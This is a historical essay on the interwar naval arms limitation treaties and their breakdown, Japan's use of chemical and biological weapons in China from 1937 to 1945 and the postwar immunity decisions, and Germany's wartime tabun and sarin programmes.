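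This system worked fairly well for counting large ships, which take years to build and are hard to conceal in peacetime, but much less well for checking their weight. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, and a ton of seawater fills about 35 cubic feet. If a cruiser is 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, and its hull fills about 70 per cent of a rectangle that size at the waterline, each extra foot of draught represents 600 × 60 × 0.7 ÷ 35, or 720 tons. A cruiser 1,000 tons over the limit would therefore float only about 17 inches deeper. An attaché could easily attribute the difference to fuel, since standard displacement excludes it and a full load could add 2,000 tons or more.

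Several navies exceeded the limits for individual ships. The table gives approximate standard displacements in tons.

| Ship or class | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *Nachi*-class cruisers, Japan | 10,000 | 11,000–13,000 |
| *Soryu* and *Hiryu*, carriers, Japan | about 10,500 | 16,000–17,000 |
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, carriers, United States | 33,000 | 36,000 |
| *Littorio*, battleship, Italy | 35,000 | 41,000 |
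| *Bismarck*, battleship, Germany | 35,000 | 42,000 |

Zimm gives a higher figure for the two Japanese carriers, more than 18,000 tons, which may include some fuel. He thinks Japanese designers exceeded the limits because they were trying to make each ship superior to its American counterpart. The United States acted more openly. It left out 3,000 tons of protection, relying on a clause that let powers add that much when strengthening existing ships against aircraft and submarines. This was a generous reading, since the American carriers were still being converted.

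Britain learned of one Italian violation by accident in 1936, when the cruiser *Gorizia* entered a dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs and British staff could see that it was far heavier than Italy had declared. Such violations gave navies better-protected or better-armed ships but did not greatly change the ratios between fleets. The four *Nachi*-class cruisers, for example, together exceeded the limit by 4,000 to 12,000 tons, at most a little more than the tonnage of one treaty cruiser.

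Codebreaking helped the negotiators more than it helped check compliance. In 1921 American codebreakers read Japanese cables that confirmed press reports from Tokyo about what Japan would accept. In 1929 Secretary of State Henry Stimson ordered a halt to American codebreaking. At the London conference the next year, the British read both American and Japanese messages.

### Japan leaves the system

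The 1930 treaty split the Japanese government. Kanji Kato, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, insisted on a 70 per cent ratio in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi replied that rejecting the compromise could start an arms race that Japan would lose. Hamaguchi appealed to Emperor Hirohito, who told him to make every effort to conclude a treaty. Kato gave way, but a fistfight broke out in the Japanese delegation in London. Hamaguchi then needed the help of the emperor and senior statesmen again to get the treaty through the Privy Council. Six weeks after the council approved it, a gunman shot him, and he died after months of illness.

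The quarrel also divided the navy. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition to the Navy Ministry's policy of limitation, especially within the Naval General Staff. Kato lost the fight over ratification, but his supporters gradually forced treaty advocates out of influential posts. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 changed the public argument. *Return to great power competition* finds that the navy lost control of the debate after 1930 and tried to regain it from 1933 by publishing many booklets and pamphlets.

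By 1934 the Japanese navy wanted a common upper limit, which meant formal equality with Britain and the United States. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Article XXIII allowed any party to end the treaty for all five powers on 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan therefore ended the treaty as the treaty allowed, though some Japanese ships already broke the limits.

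A second London conference opened in December 1935. Britain and the United States refused to accept parity with Japan, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The remaining powers showed little alarm. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote, "So now for a naval race!" Political leaders in Washington and London expected to win such a race, and both governments had sent less senior delegations than in 1930.

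### Germany, the escalator clauses and the Yamato

Britain tried to limit the German navy separately. The Treaty of Versailles had banned all German submarines, and battleships above 10,000 tons, but Germany was already rearming. In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935, Britain accepted a German surface fleet of up to 35 per cent of its own. Germany could build submarines up to 45 per cent of the British total, or up to parity if it decided that circumstances required it. Thirty-five per cent of Britain's Washington ceiling for capital ships was 183,750 tons, enough for five ships of the maximum size. Germany also accepted the treaty limits on individual ships, which the *Bismarck* exceeded.

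Hitler denounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, four months before he invaded Poland. By then Germany had still not built its surface fleet up to 35 per cent of British tonnage, less because of the agreement than because its shipyards could not have produced many more large warships in four years. Britain had gained a promise that barely constrained Germany in the short term, and in return had consented to Germany breaking the naval terms of Versailles.

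Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936, which dropped the ceilings on total tonnage. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limits only individual ships. A capital ship could still weigh up to 35,000 tons, but its guns could be no larger than 14 inches. Each party also had to announce its annual building programme and send details of each ship at least four months before laying its keel. This notice would give rivals time to respond, so no power needed to build early for fear of a surprise.

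The treaty contained two ways to adjust if other powers did not cooperate. One returned the gun limit from 14 inches to 16 if any signatory of the Washington treaty had failed to accept the lower limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it. The United States then gave its new *North Carolina* class 16-inch guns, but Britain had already begun the *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* with 14-inch guns and could not change them without a long delay. Britain had prepared early to comply and ended up with weaker guns than the United States, which had waited.

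Article 25 was the escalator clause proper. If a state outside the treaty built or authorised a ship above the limits, a party could exceed them too. It had to explain its plans and consult the other parties, and could go ahead after three months. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, the treaty contained no automatic increase in displacement, so the change required diplomacy. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building ships above 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to tell them. They treated the refusal as grounds to invoke the clause, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The United States used this allowance for its *Iowa* class, while Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being.

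They were right to suspect Japan but underestimated what it was building. The Japanese navy had begun designing much larger battleships in 1934. It laid down the *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, launched it on 8 August 1940 and commissioned it on 16 December 1941, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The ship had a standard displacement of about 64,000 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. Japan began a sister ship, the *Musashi*, in March 1938. Neither ship broke the Washington treaty, which did not forbid design work and had expired ten months before work on the *Yamato*'s hull began. According to Zimm, American naval intelligence in 1942 still estimated the *Yamato* at 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns.

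### The war-suspension clause and September 1939

The Washington treaty's drafters did not expect its limits to survive a major war. Under Article XXII, a power could notify the other parties and suspend most of its obligations for the duration of a war that, in its own opinion, affected its naval security. The other parties would then consult, and if they could not agree on changes to the treaty, any of them could suspend its obligations too. Only two obligations would remain: not to turn ships marked for scrapping back into warships, and not to seize warships being built in a power's own yards for other countries. After the war, all the parties were to meet to decide what changes the treaty needed.

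This clause let a country at war lawfully suspend its treaty obligations, and gave its rivals notice that they might need to build more warships. It also meant that one regional war could release every party from the limits. If the Washington treaty had still been in force in September 1939, Britain or France could have suspended it because of the war with Germany. Japan and the United States could then have done the same, though neither was yet fighting a European power.

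The Washington treaty had expired over two and a half years before Britain and France declared war on Germany. The 1936 London treaty was still in force, but its Article 24 allowed a party at war to suspend any or all of its obligations if it promptly told the others which ones. By then the obligations included little else besides limits on individual ships and the duty to announce new ones. Instead of responding to the war by building larger battleships, Britain stopped work in October 1939 on the *Lion* and *Temeraire*, two battleships of about 40,000 tons, because it needed the steel and workers for smaller ships and other urgent tasks.

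The naval treaties give no direct evidence about whether states at war will respect limits on the weapons they own, because the five powers abandoned the ratios before any of them fought another. They had kept most of the Washington limits while they expected peace. The building race that followed began before the great-power war and influenced when it came. By December 1941 Japanese leaders could see that the American fleet would soon outgrow theirs.

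### Why the system broke down

Japan's full-scale war with China began in July 1937, two and a half years after Japan gave notice, so it cannot explain the decision to leave. The earlier seizure of Manchuria matters more, because it isolated Japan and gave the armed forces more power at home. German rearmament is also unlikely to have been the main cause, since Britain signed its naval agreement with Germany six months after Japan's notice. But German and Italian naval building made it harder for Britain to accept a lower limit in the Pacific, since it might have to fight in both oceans.

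Domestic politics explains why Japan accepted a limit of 60 per cent of American capital-ship strength in 1922 but rejected a similar ratio in 1934. Its leaders heard military objections both times. In 1922 a respected navy minister led the delegation and could restrain his officers, and in 1930 Hamaguchi had the emperor's support. By 1936, Dingman writes in his U.S. Naval Institute article, nobody in Tokyo dared stand up to the admirals. Some diplomats and generals warned the admirals that they would provoke an arms race, but the warnings had no effect.

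Those admirals opposed the unequal ratio because 60 per cent was too little under their planning rules, and war games made them doubt the strategy meant to close the gap. Zimm writes that Japanese players never managed both to locate the American fleet and to predict its route well enough to concentrate their attacks. The ratio had also become a matter of status, and Japan demanded equality as a great power. British and American leaders refused, partly because they were convinced of their superior resources and perhaps, Dingman suggests, of their racial superiority.

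Changes in American shipbuilding help explain when Japan left the treaties. For years the United States had not built all the cruisers and destroyers it was allowed, so in 1936 the two fleets were close to 10:7 in total tonnage, roughly the ratio Japan's navy had wanted. But in 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt began to build up the American fleet, and a year later Congress approved more than a hundred ships. If both countries stayed in the treaties and built to their limits, Japan's position would get worse. Leaving made it worse still, and on 1 December 1941 the United States had 82 major surface warships under construction while Japan had 21.

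New technology probably played a smaller part in the Japanese decision, although longer-range carriers and submarines weakened the assumption that distance would protect Japan. Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) concludes that the system was vulnerable because it did not cover every important power or every kind of weapon. But the treaties' opponents in Japan mainly wanted more of the existing weapons, rather than freedom to develop new ones, and after 1936 they spent heavily on the largest battleships ever built.

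The political and economic conditions behind the treaties had changed as well. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the Washington limits followed a direction governments had already chosen. In 1919 Britain told its armed forces to assume in their budgets that it would fight no great war for ten years. Political leaders in the 1920s also believed cutting arms spending would help their economies. By the mid-1930s government spending, including spending on warships, seemed to be bringing growth back. This removed a reason for compromise in all three countries, though only Japan gave notice.

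### Did the treaties weaken the democracies?

Samuel Eliot Morison, an American admiral who wrote a widely read history of the navy in the Second World War, thought the treaties had been a disaster. He blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless and forcing Americans to retake the islands with terrible losses. Many American officers had complained in 1922 that the ban on bases would prevent them from protecting the Philippines.

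Without the treaties, however, the United States might not have built the ships and bases that Morison wished it had. At one point in the 1920s, Congress authorised eight large cruisers but funded only two. The ban on Pacific bases ended with the Washington treaty in 1936, yet in February 1939 the House of Representatives refused to fund harbour works at Guam. Japan would also have been free to build more. The navy it wanted in 1921 included eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and an American government that would not fill its treaty quota might not have kept a five-to-three lead.

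After the war, Japanese writers often concluded, contrary to Morison, that Japan had prospered under the treaties and might have avoided war if its politicians had resisted the admirals. Britain also benefited, though less obviously. It could no longer afford to outbuild the United States, and Hall argues that the treaties let it give up naval supremacy gracefully by calling the change "parity".

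The limits also affected how each navy prepared to fight. Dingman, drawing on research by John Kuehn, argues in the U.S. Naval Institute article that the limits pushed American officers to innovate. They could not rely on bases in the western Pacific, so they planned for a long advance and improved their carriers and submarines. British admirals, by contrast, continued to trust in capital ships and the base at Singapore, and the Japanese spent too much on preparing for a decisive battle and too little on intelligence and protection against submarines. The effect of the treaties is hard to separate from that of tight budgets, which also forced the Americans to find cheaper solutions. All three navies worked under treaty limits, so the limits alone cannot explain why one adapted better than the others.

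The democracies' greater problem may have come after 1936. Britain and the United States had correctly assumed that they could outbuild Japan, but large warships took three or four years to complete. Congress voted to double the American fleet only in the summer of 1940, after Germany had defeated France. Most of those ships were still unfinished when Japan attacked.

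## Japanese chemical and biological warfare in China, 1937–1945

Japan began its full-scale war with China in July 1937, six months after it left the naval treaties. Its army used gas there from the first year until at least 1944, and from 1940 it also spread plague and other diseases. China had no gas of its own and few masks. From December 1941 the Japanese army had orders not to use gas against American and British forces, which could retaliate with gas.

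### Agents and code names

The Japanese army began making gas in 1929 at a factory on Okunoshima, a small island near Hiroshima. Doglia (2018) finds that Japan used the factory's output almost exclusively against China. Yuki Tanaka, a researcher cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*, contends that the government removed the island from maps in 1939 to keep the factory secret.

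The army referred to its gases by colour. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Description of the ACW*, a guide to the chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China, lists the codes.

| Code | Chemical | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Mustard gas, lewisite | Blisters the skin and injures the eyes and lungs |
| Blue | Phosgene | Attacks the lungs |
| Brown | Hydrogen cyanide | Stops the body from using oxygen |
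| Red | Diphenylcyanoarsine, diphenylchloroarsine | Causes sneezing and vomiting |
| Green | Chloroacetophenone | Causes tears |
| White | Trichloroarsine | Makes smoke, in a mixture with Blue |

Lewisite is an arsenic compound that acts faster than mustard gas. The codes helped to hide what units were doing, as did the army's habit of calling its chemical troops "smoke" units. *Japanese Smoke Warfare*, in the wartime American intelligence bulletin *Tactical and Technical Trends*, attributes this habit to a wish to allay suspicion.

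In June 1938 Chinese troops near Anking, on the Yangtze, took attack plans marked "burn after use" from the bodies of Japanese officers. The plans called for hundreds of cylinders of "green gas", which Chinese officials told the League of Nations and the American embassy was chlorine. The officials were probably wrong, because green was the Japanese code for tear gas. Colonel Joseph Stilwell, the American military attaché, doubted that Japan had used chlorine but was satisfied that it had often used tear and sneezing gas.

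### From trials to routine use

China dated the first gas attack to 18 July 1937, eleven days after the war began. In October the Japanese army set up a field laboratory in Shanghai to study how well the Chinese were prepared for gas. Wakabayashi, in *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, uses records of the Kwantung Army, Japan's force in Manchuria, to show that the first attacks were tests, partly to practise for a war with the Soviet Union. Many field commanders objected because they thought gas demeaning and feared that their troops would come to rely on it. These objections restrained the army for less than a year. By the spring of 1938 the Chinese were resisting so fiercely that Japanese units treated gas as an everyday necessity.

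Field Marshal Shunroku Hata, who commanded Japanese forces in central China that year, later told American interrogators that headquarters in Tokyo had approved his request to use tear and sneezing gas. His troops used both in their advance on Hankow. British officers in Hong Kong analysed a captured canister and found diphenylcyanoarsine mixed with pumice, which made it burn slowly and give off toxic smoke.

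Japanese troops had probably begun trying blister agents as well. After fighting at Matang in July 1938, a British doctor, H. Talbot, examined nineteen Chinese soldiers with damaged lungs, eyes and skin. One had lost both eyes and two had lost one each. Talbot expected five to die, and four others had died before he could see them. He diagnosed mustard gas, but an officer of the US Chemical Warfare Service who read his report thought lewisite more likely, because mustard gas seldom blinds people permanently. The officer suspected a small field test.

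On 13 May 1939 Imperial Headquarters issued Army Directive 452, which told units in occupied territory to "employ special material yellow and study its operational value". The original is missing, but the *Asahi* newspaper reported in 1994 that the text survives in microfilmed army papers. Wakabayashi regards it as conclusive evidence that the high command ordered troops to use lethal gas rather than merely supplying it. If the doctors were right about Matang, the directive extended a practice that was already ten months old.

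The best-known gas attack came in October 1941, after Chinese troops broke through the ring of strongpoints around Ichang, a river port in central China. The Japanese fired gas shells at them from the rear and flanks. A Chinese military spokesman first reported 340 shells, then more than 1,000 shells and 300 aircraft bombs. American chemical officers thought the larger figures fitted the casualties better and that the main agent was probably lewisite. The historians Kentaro Awaya and Yoshiaki Yoshimi conclude from Japanese records that only the gas prevented a disastrous defeat.

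An American officer who later investigated the attack confirmed 1,600 casualties, including 600 deaths. The death rate was 37.5 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent among British mustard gas casualties in the First World War. Unrecorded lighter cases may explain some of the difference, but protection also mattered. British soldiers had respirators, whereas many Chinese soldiers breathed through cloth wrapped around crushed charcoal or pebbles.

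### Who authorised gas

The chemical staff of the US Army's Pacific headquarters (Office of the Chief Chemical Officer, GHQ, AFPAC) completed the *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* in Tokyo in May 1946. The report concluded that the chief of the Army General Staff had authorised the use of gas in China, probably without first asking Emperor Hirohito. Most officers questioned for the report said that only the emperor could have authorised its use against the Western powers.

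These witnesses feared prosecution and had reason to protect the emperor. The government had also ordered officials to destroy the surviving records on the day Japan announced its surrender. Later evidence implicates Hirohito more directly. According to a history excerpted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan’s Biochemical Warfare* (2005), he approved a request in July 1940 to let the commander in southern China use gas. Japanese historians generally agree that directives such as number 452 normally went out with his knowledge and approval.

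All the Japanese officers whom the Americans questioned denied having used lethal gas. They argued that tear and sneezing gases were lawful because they caused neither death nor lasting injury. Former prime minister Hideki Tojo pointed out that American police used such gases too. But a secret Japanese army training document of April 1939, which the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer reprinted, describes Chinese soldiers dying of asphyxiation from "special smoke", the army's name for these agents. Japanese troops also often disabled Chinese soldiers with irritants and then killed them with bayonets or bullets, according to Awaya, so a count of deaths from gas would miss these men.

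### How many attacks

Chinese sources provide the three main totals, each based on different records.

| Source of the count | Period | Attacks | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese announcement, 1941 | July 1937 – autumn 1941 | 876 | none given |
| Nationalist government, 1946 | 1937–1945 | 1,312 | 36,968, including 2,086 deaths |
| Ji Xueren, 1991 | 1937–1945 | 2,091 | about 80,000 |

American intelligence saw no way to check the first figure. The second covers mainly the Nationalist government's regular army, so it leaves out most attacks on Communist guerrillas. Ji, a researcher in the Chinese army, added evidence from army telegrams and Japanese prisoners of war. Wakabayashi notes in *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* that Ji's book also had a political purpose, since China wanted Japan to take full responsibility for some two million gas shells and canisters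 it had left behind. But Awaya, who had worked with the Japanese records, found that Ji's account matched them on many points.

By Ji's count, Japan used gas 1,668 times against regular troops, causing over 47,000 casualties, and 423 times in operations against guerrillas, causing over 33,000. That is about 28 casualties per attack on regular troops and 78 per attack on guerrillas, many of whose supporters were civilians. The attacks on guerrillas were part of the "Three-All" campaigns in northern China, in which Japanese troops had orders to burn, kill and loot everything. At Beituan, a village in Hebei province, gas and the troops who used it reportedly killed or injured more than 800 civilians.

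Ji could identify the gas in only 671 of the 2,091 attacks. It was mustard or another lethal gas in 125 of those (19 per cent). The lethal share among all the attacks might be lower, because blister burns are easier to recognise days later than the effects of sneezing gas.

### Plague, cholera and experiments on prisoners

SIPRI dates Japan's biological weapons programme from 1934. Its centre was Unit 731, at Pingfang near Harbin in Manchuria, under the army doctor Shiro Ishii. The unit's staff infected prisoners with plague, anthrax, cholera and other diseases and dissected some of them alive. One of its former officers testified that at least 3,000 prisoners had died there. Japanese researchers also tested gas on captives. Tanaka describes one experiment in which they made Chinese prisoners drink a chemical agent and another in which they dropped it into a man's eyes. Ji lists 39 cases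 of gas experiments, with some 3,000 deaths, though some of these deaths may also be included in Unit 731's total.

In October 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped grain and plague-infected fleas on Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai. About a hundred people died in the outbreak that followed. A similar attack hit Changde, in central China, in November 1941. Ishii wanted such outbreaks to look natural, and he largely succeeded. When China told its allies in 1942 that Japan had attacked four Chinese cities with plague, British and American specialists did not believe the claim.

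In the summer of 1942, as the Japanese army withdrew from parts of Zhejiang and Jiangxi provinces, Ishii's men contaminated wells and food with cholera and other diseases. Japanese troops then entered some of the contaminated areas. A Japanese soldier captured later in the war told the Americans that more than 10,000 of these troops had fallen ill and at least 1,700 had died, mostly of cholera. His figures are second-hand, but they suggest that biological weapons could seriously harm the army that used them.

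Estimates of Chinese deaths from biological warfare range from several hundred to several hundred thousand. The low figures count only deaths in outbreaks that doctors traced to particular attacks, so they miss victims in places without doctors. The high figures include whole epidemics in regions where war and the movement of refugees were already spreading disease, and nobody can now say how many of those people would have died without the attacks.

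Hirohito's role in germ warfare is less certain than his role in gas warfare. According to the history excerpted by Far Outliers, he sanctioned the first experimental use of germ weapons in 1940, but no surviving document directly links him to it.

### Why Japan used gas in China

Japan's orders on gas depended on the enemy. When its army moved into southern French Indochina in July 1941, the chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, explicitly prohibited gas, a year after the emperor had approved its use in southern China. A similar order followed when Japan attacked the United States and Britain. Tojo told his American interrogators that he had opposed using gas against them because Japan could never match American production and its crowded cities were vulnerable to air attack. He had reason to give them an acceptable answer, but the 1941 orders support his account.

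Japan's legal obligations cannot explain why it showed restraint towards the Americans but not in China. The Geneva Protocol, which Japan had not ratified, protected neither Chinese nor American soldiers, and the older Hague rule against poison applied to both. The 1899 Declaration, which China had joined, gave the Chinese slightly more protection on paper, at least until the United States, a non-party, entered the war. Tojo listed international law among his reasons for restraint towards the Americans, but that reason would have applied equally in China.

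Racial contempt probably made it easier to gas villages and experiment on prisoners. Its effect is hard to separate from that of China's weakness, because most of the people Japanese officers despised could not retaliate. The prohibition in Indochina slightly favours the retaliation explanation, since most people there were also Asian. However, the colony's garrison was under French command, so an officer who cared only about race might have given the same order.

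Military need helps explain why Japan wanted to use gas, which China's inability to retaliate does not. Japanese units in China were often outnumbered, and they used gas more as resistance grew and when they risked losing a position, as at Ichang. They had less reason to use it against the Western powers in early 1942, when they were winning without it. If need were the only factor, we would expect Japan to have used gas against the Americans from 1943, when it was losing, but its leaders still refused to authorise it. The evidence best fits the explanation that Japan used gas where it was useful and the enemy could not retaliate.

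Biological warfare followed the same pattern, with the further safeguard that a victim who blames nature for an epidemic has no reason to retaliate.

### What Washington and London knew

On 15 November 1941, three weeks before Pearl Harbor, Brigadier General Sherman Miles of US Army intelligence completed a file on Japanese gas warfare, numbered I.B. 152-A. The president was first on its distribution list. The file included Talbot's medical report, the Anking plans and an American journalist's account of Ichang. Miles warned that most Chinese reports were unconfirmed, but he found the evidence conclusive in a few cases. He predicted that the Japanese would use gas "whenever and wherever it seems necessary or profitable".

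Wakabayashi finds the American response strangely indifferent. The United States was already imposing trade sanctions on Japan, and its newspapers were condemning other Japanese atrocities, so it would have been useful to accuse Japan of using gas as well.

In June 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt warned that if Japan continued to use gas against China or any other ally, the United States would treat this as an attack on itself and retaliate "in kind and in full measure". In June 1943 he promised that the United States would not use gas first and threatened the same retaliation against any Axis country that did. On its face, the 1942 warning gave China a deterrent that it could not provide for itself.

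The United States never carried out the threat on China's behalf. In July 1942, a month after the first warning, the Chinese ambassador Wellington Koo submitted detailed evidence of gas attacks to the Pacific War Council in London. Britain, the United States and the other members ignored it. One Japanese historian suspects Winston Churchill hoped Japan would use its gas against the Soviet Union, but admits he cannot prove it.

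The United States also had more ordinary reasons for not retaliating. American forces could not have waged gas warfare on a large scale in Asia until late in the war, and Roosevelt detested gas. Retaliation might also have led to gas attacks on Allied troops elsewhere and on Chinese soldiers who had no masks. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with declared policy, and that the needs of the alliance shaped both.

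Japan became more cautious about gas in 1942. Its chemical warfare school stopped offensive training, and most offensive gas units in the field disbanded or took on other work. Officials at the school attributed this to the emperor, who feared that troops would use gas without permission. The timing fits Roosevelt's first warning, but a general fear of American industry could also explain the change. Tojo said that the warning had strengthened a view he already held. In China the change was limited. According to Tojo and Hata, the policy of using tear and sneezing gas there lasted until at least late 1944. A Chinese general also reported finding artillery shells filled with hydrogen cyanide in 1943. The Japanese seem to have believed Roosevelt's threat about gas attacks on American soldiers but discounted it for attacks on the Chinese.

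### Immunity and the Tokyo trial

After Japan surrendered, American lawyers collected evidence of Japanese gas warfare for the war crimes trial in Tokyo. The US Chemical Warfare Service was also studying it, to see whether any Japanese methods were "worthy of adoption". The Service had little interest in a conviction that might make its own weapons harder to justify.

Colonel Thomas H. Morrow, an American prosecutor, spent March and April 1946 gathering evidence in China. He located an army doctor who had examined 30 or 40 burned soldiers from Ichang, and the general who had found the cyanide shells and still had his notes on their contents. A draft brief of 13 May listed poison gas among Japan's crimes.

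Lieutenant Colonel John Beebe of the Chemical Warfare Service, who co-wrote the policy volume of the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer, had questioned Tojo and Hata. By 24 May the prosecutors had cut Morrow's testimony from the brief and added arguments from Beebe's interviews. They now wrote that Japan had used gas only in emergencies, that most of it was not blister gas, and that it had caused only a small part of China's 3.8 million casualties, about 1 per cent by the Nationalist count. They also repeated Tojo's question about the atomic bomb, which the defence could have raised in court.

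Morrow still presented a report on gas over two days in August 1946. His superiors then sent him back to the United States without explanation, and the prosecution dropped the subject. The tribunal sentenced Tojo and six others to death for other crimes. Wakabayashi suggests that accusing Japan was awkward for the Americans because they had used atomic bombs and had considered using chemicals to kill plants there.

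The evidence on biological warfare was weaker. David Sutton, the prosecution lawyer who investigated it, found doctors who had treated plague victims but nobody who had seen the aircraft, and he advised against a charge. Ishii and his colleagues could have supplied the missing proof, but American intelligence officers were questioning them to get their research results. The United States eventually gave Ishii and about two dozen of his scientists immunity in return for their data.

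The Soviet Union held its own trial at Khabarovsk in December 1949, prosecuting twelve Japanese servicemen for biological warfare. The University of Virginia School of Law describes them as members of Unit 731. The court sentenced them to between two and 25 years in labour camps, but American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda. Historians also gave little attention to Japan's gas attacks for decades, and many general histories continued to state that armies had used poison gas only in the First World War.

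## Nerve agents and gas stockpiles in the Second World War

The gases Japan used in China were already known to chemists by the end of the First World War. Germany developed a new type, the nerve agents, and by early 1945 it had made about 12,000 tons of one of them, tabun. The Allies did not know tabun existed, yet Germany never used it in battle. German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too.

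### From insecticide to tabun

In 1934 the chemist Gerhard Schrader began looking for new insecticides at the German chemical company IG Farben. He worked first with fluorine compounds and then with phosphorus compounds, and on 23 December 1936 he prepared tabun. It belonged to a promising group of insecticides but was extremely poisonous to mammals. According to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, exposure to a single spilled drop gave Schrader narrowed pupils, a headache and difficulty breathing.

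A 1935 decree required German inventors to report anything of possible military value. The army received a sample of tabun in May 1937 and saw its value at once, and the patent applications became secret. SIPRI finds no published record that Schrader helped to turn tabun into a weapon. Army scientists led that work, partly at Spandau in Berlin. An organisation chart by the historian Florian Schmaltz shows a laboratory for sarin and tabun there.

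Nerve agents block an enzyme that the body needs to switch off signals from nerves to muscles and glands. The muscles then go into spasm and stop working, and the victim suffocates. A lethal dose of inhaled tabun or sarin kills in one to ten minutes, whereas phosgene takes four to 24 hours. Mustard gas also acts slowly. By SIPRI's estimates, the lethal dose of inhaled phosgene is eight times that of tabun and 32 times that of sarin.

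Armies already had gases that killed quickly, such as hydrogen cyanide, but needed huge bombs to deliver enough of them. Mustard gas worked well in artillery shells, but its delayed effect was of little use to troops who wanted to attack within minutes. Nerve agents acted quickly and were effective in small shells, so they suited mobile warfare much better than the older gases.

### The factory at Dyhernfurth

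The German army opened a pilot plant for tabun in 1939. Germany then built a full-scale factory at Dyhernfurth (now Brzeg Dolny, Poland), near Breslau in Silesia. The state owned the factory, and Anorgana, a subsidiary of IG Farben, ran it. At the later trial of IG Farben's managers, Anorgana's business manager told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that the factory could not make a profit because the state was both owner and customer. The managers on trial had good reason to play down what they had gained from the war.

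Production began in April 1942 and stopped early in 1945. The factory could make 1,000 tons a month but averaged only about 360, for a total of 12,000 tons over about 33 months. It still used more of its capacity than most German gas factories, which together ran at 10 to 12 per cent. The government wanted spare capacity that it could use at short notice, and later in the war it also ran short of shell casings to fill.

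Concentration camp prisoners did much of the dangerous work. WW2 Aerial Recon Studies' *The Dyhernfurth Chemical Weapons Plant, Poland* describes two subcamps of the Gross-Rosen concentration camp at the site. Prisoners in the first filled bombs and shells with tabun, and in 1943 the SS opened a second, larger camp to provide labour for expanding the factory. The prisoners numbered about 3,000 and, according to the 45 Aid Society, an organisation of Holocaust survivors and their families, were Poles, Jews and Soviet prisoners of war. A leak during filling could kill within minutes. German researchers reportedly tested nerve agents on some prisoners.

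In early February 1945, after Soviet troops had overrun the town, the German army mounted an operation to destroy the tabun stored there. Soviet forces still captured the factory and reportedly restarted production in September 1946.

### Why Germany made so little sarin

Schrader's team prepared sarin in 1938. It was more poisonous than tabun and evaporated much more readily, but it was much harder to manufacture. The last stage of the process corroded ordinary equipment, so the pilot plants needed quartz and silver parts. Chemists took years to find a process suitable for a large factory.

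Construction of the sarin factory began only in September 1943, at Falkenhagen, south-east of Berlin. IG Farben, the army and the SS quarrelled over who should control it. It also had a lower priority than a neighbouring plant for chlorine trifluoride, a chemical that sets fire to cloth and asphalt. The army, navy and air force had all rejected this chemical as a weapon by autumn 1944, but the SS still recommended making it. The sarin factory was unfinished when Soviet troops approached, and the Germans dismantled much of it in January and February 1945.

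SIPRI estimates that Germany made no more than about 500 kilograms of sarin, though it notes claims of up to 10 tons. *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents* gives 60 tons. Even 60 tons would be less than four days' output at the 500 tons a month planned for Falkenhagen. In 1944 the Nobel laureate Richard Kuhn found an even more poisonous agent, soman, but it was too late for Germany to develop it.

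### What German experts believed

German chemical officers thought their country was far behind in gas warfare because the Treaty of Versailles had closed its gas factories and laboratories. Some of the people who rebuilt the programme in the 1930s believed they were at least fifteen years behind their likely enemies. They found it hard to believe that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had missed nerve agents, which a German chemist had discovered by accident.

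German experts took ambiguous evidence as a sign that their enemies had nerve agents or other new gases. According to a story that SIPRI describes as often quoted, they noticed that American publications no longer mentioned certain insecticide research and concluded that the Americans had found nerve agents. The Americans were concealing DDT, an insecticide that they wanted for their troops. The mistake is understandable, because Germany had made its own insecticide patents secret when they led to tabun. German experts also worried about a long-established school of phosphorus chemistry at Kazan in the Soviet Union. When they found new chemicals in the filters of captured Allied masks, they suspected an unknown gas, but the Allies had added the chemicals to protect against hydrogen cyanide.

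The best-known evidence of German beliefs comes from a conference at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia on 15 May 1943. Otto Ambros, an IG Farben chemist who headed a government committee on chemical weapons, described it to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. He said he had shown Hitler a table of how much gas the General Staff required and how much was in stock and in production. Hitler was disappointed that production of most types met less than half the requirement, and asked what the other side was doing. Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, might be able to make more of it than Germany could.

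Hitler answered that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros testified that he then told Hitler he had good reason to think tabun was known abroad too. He claimed that it had appeared in print as early as 1902 and that patents described both agents. If Germany used them, he said, other countries would soon be able to copy them and make much larger quantities. This argument relied on published chemistry, unlike the DDT story, in which German experts relied on what the Americans had stopped publishing.

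Ambros's testimony is weak evidence of exactly what was said. He gave it years later as a defendant, in answer to questions from his own side, and it helped him appear to have discouraged gas warfare. The tribunal sentenced him to eight years in prison for his part in IG Farben's use of slave labour. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* attributes his warning to the memoirs of Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who was also at the conference. But the words it quotes match Ambros's testimony, so they are not a second witness's account. Speer separately testified that he had opposed gas, which makes the general account more plausible but does not confirm what Ambros told Hitler.

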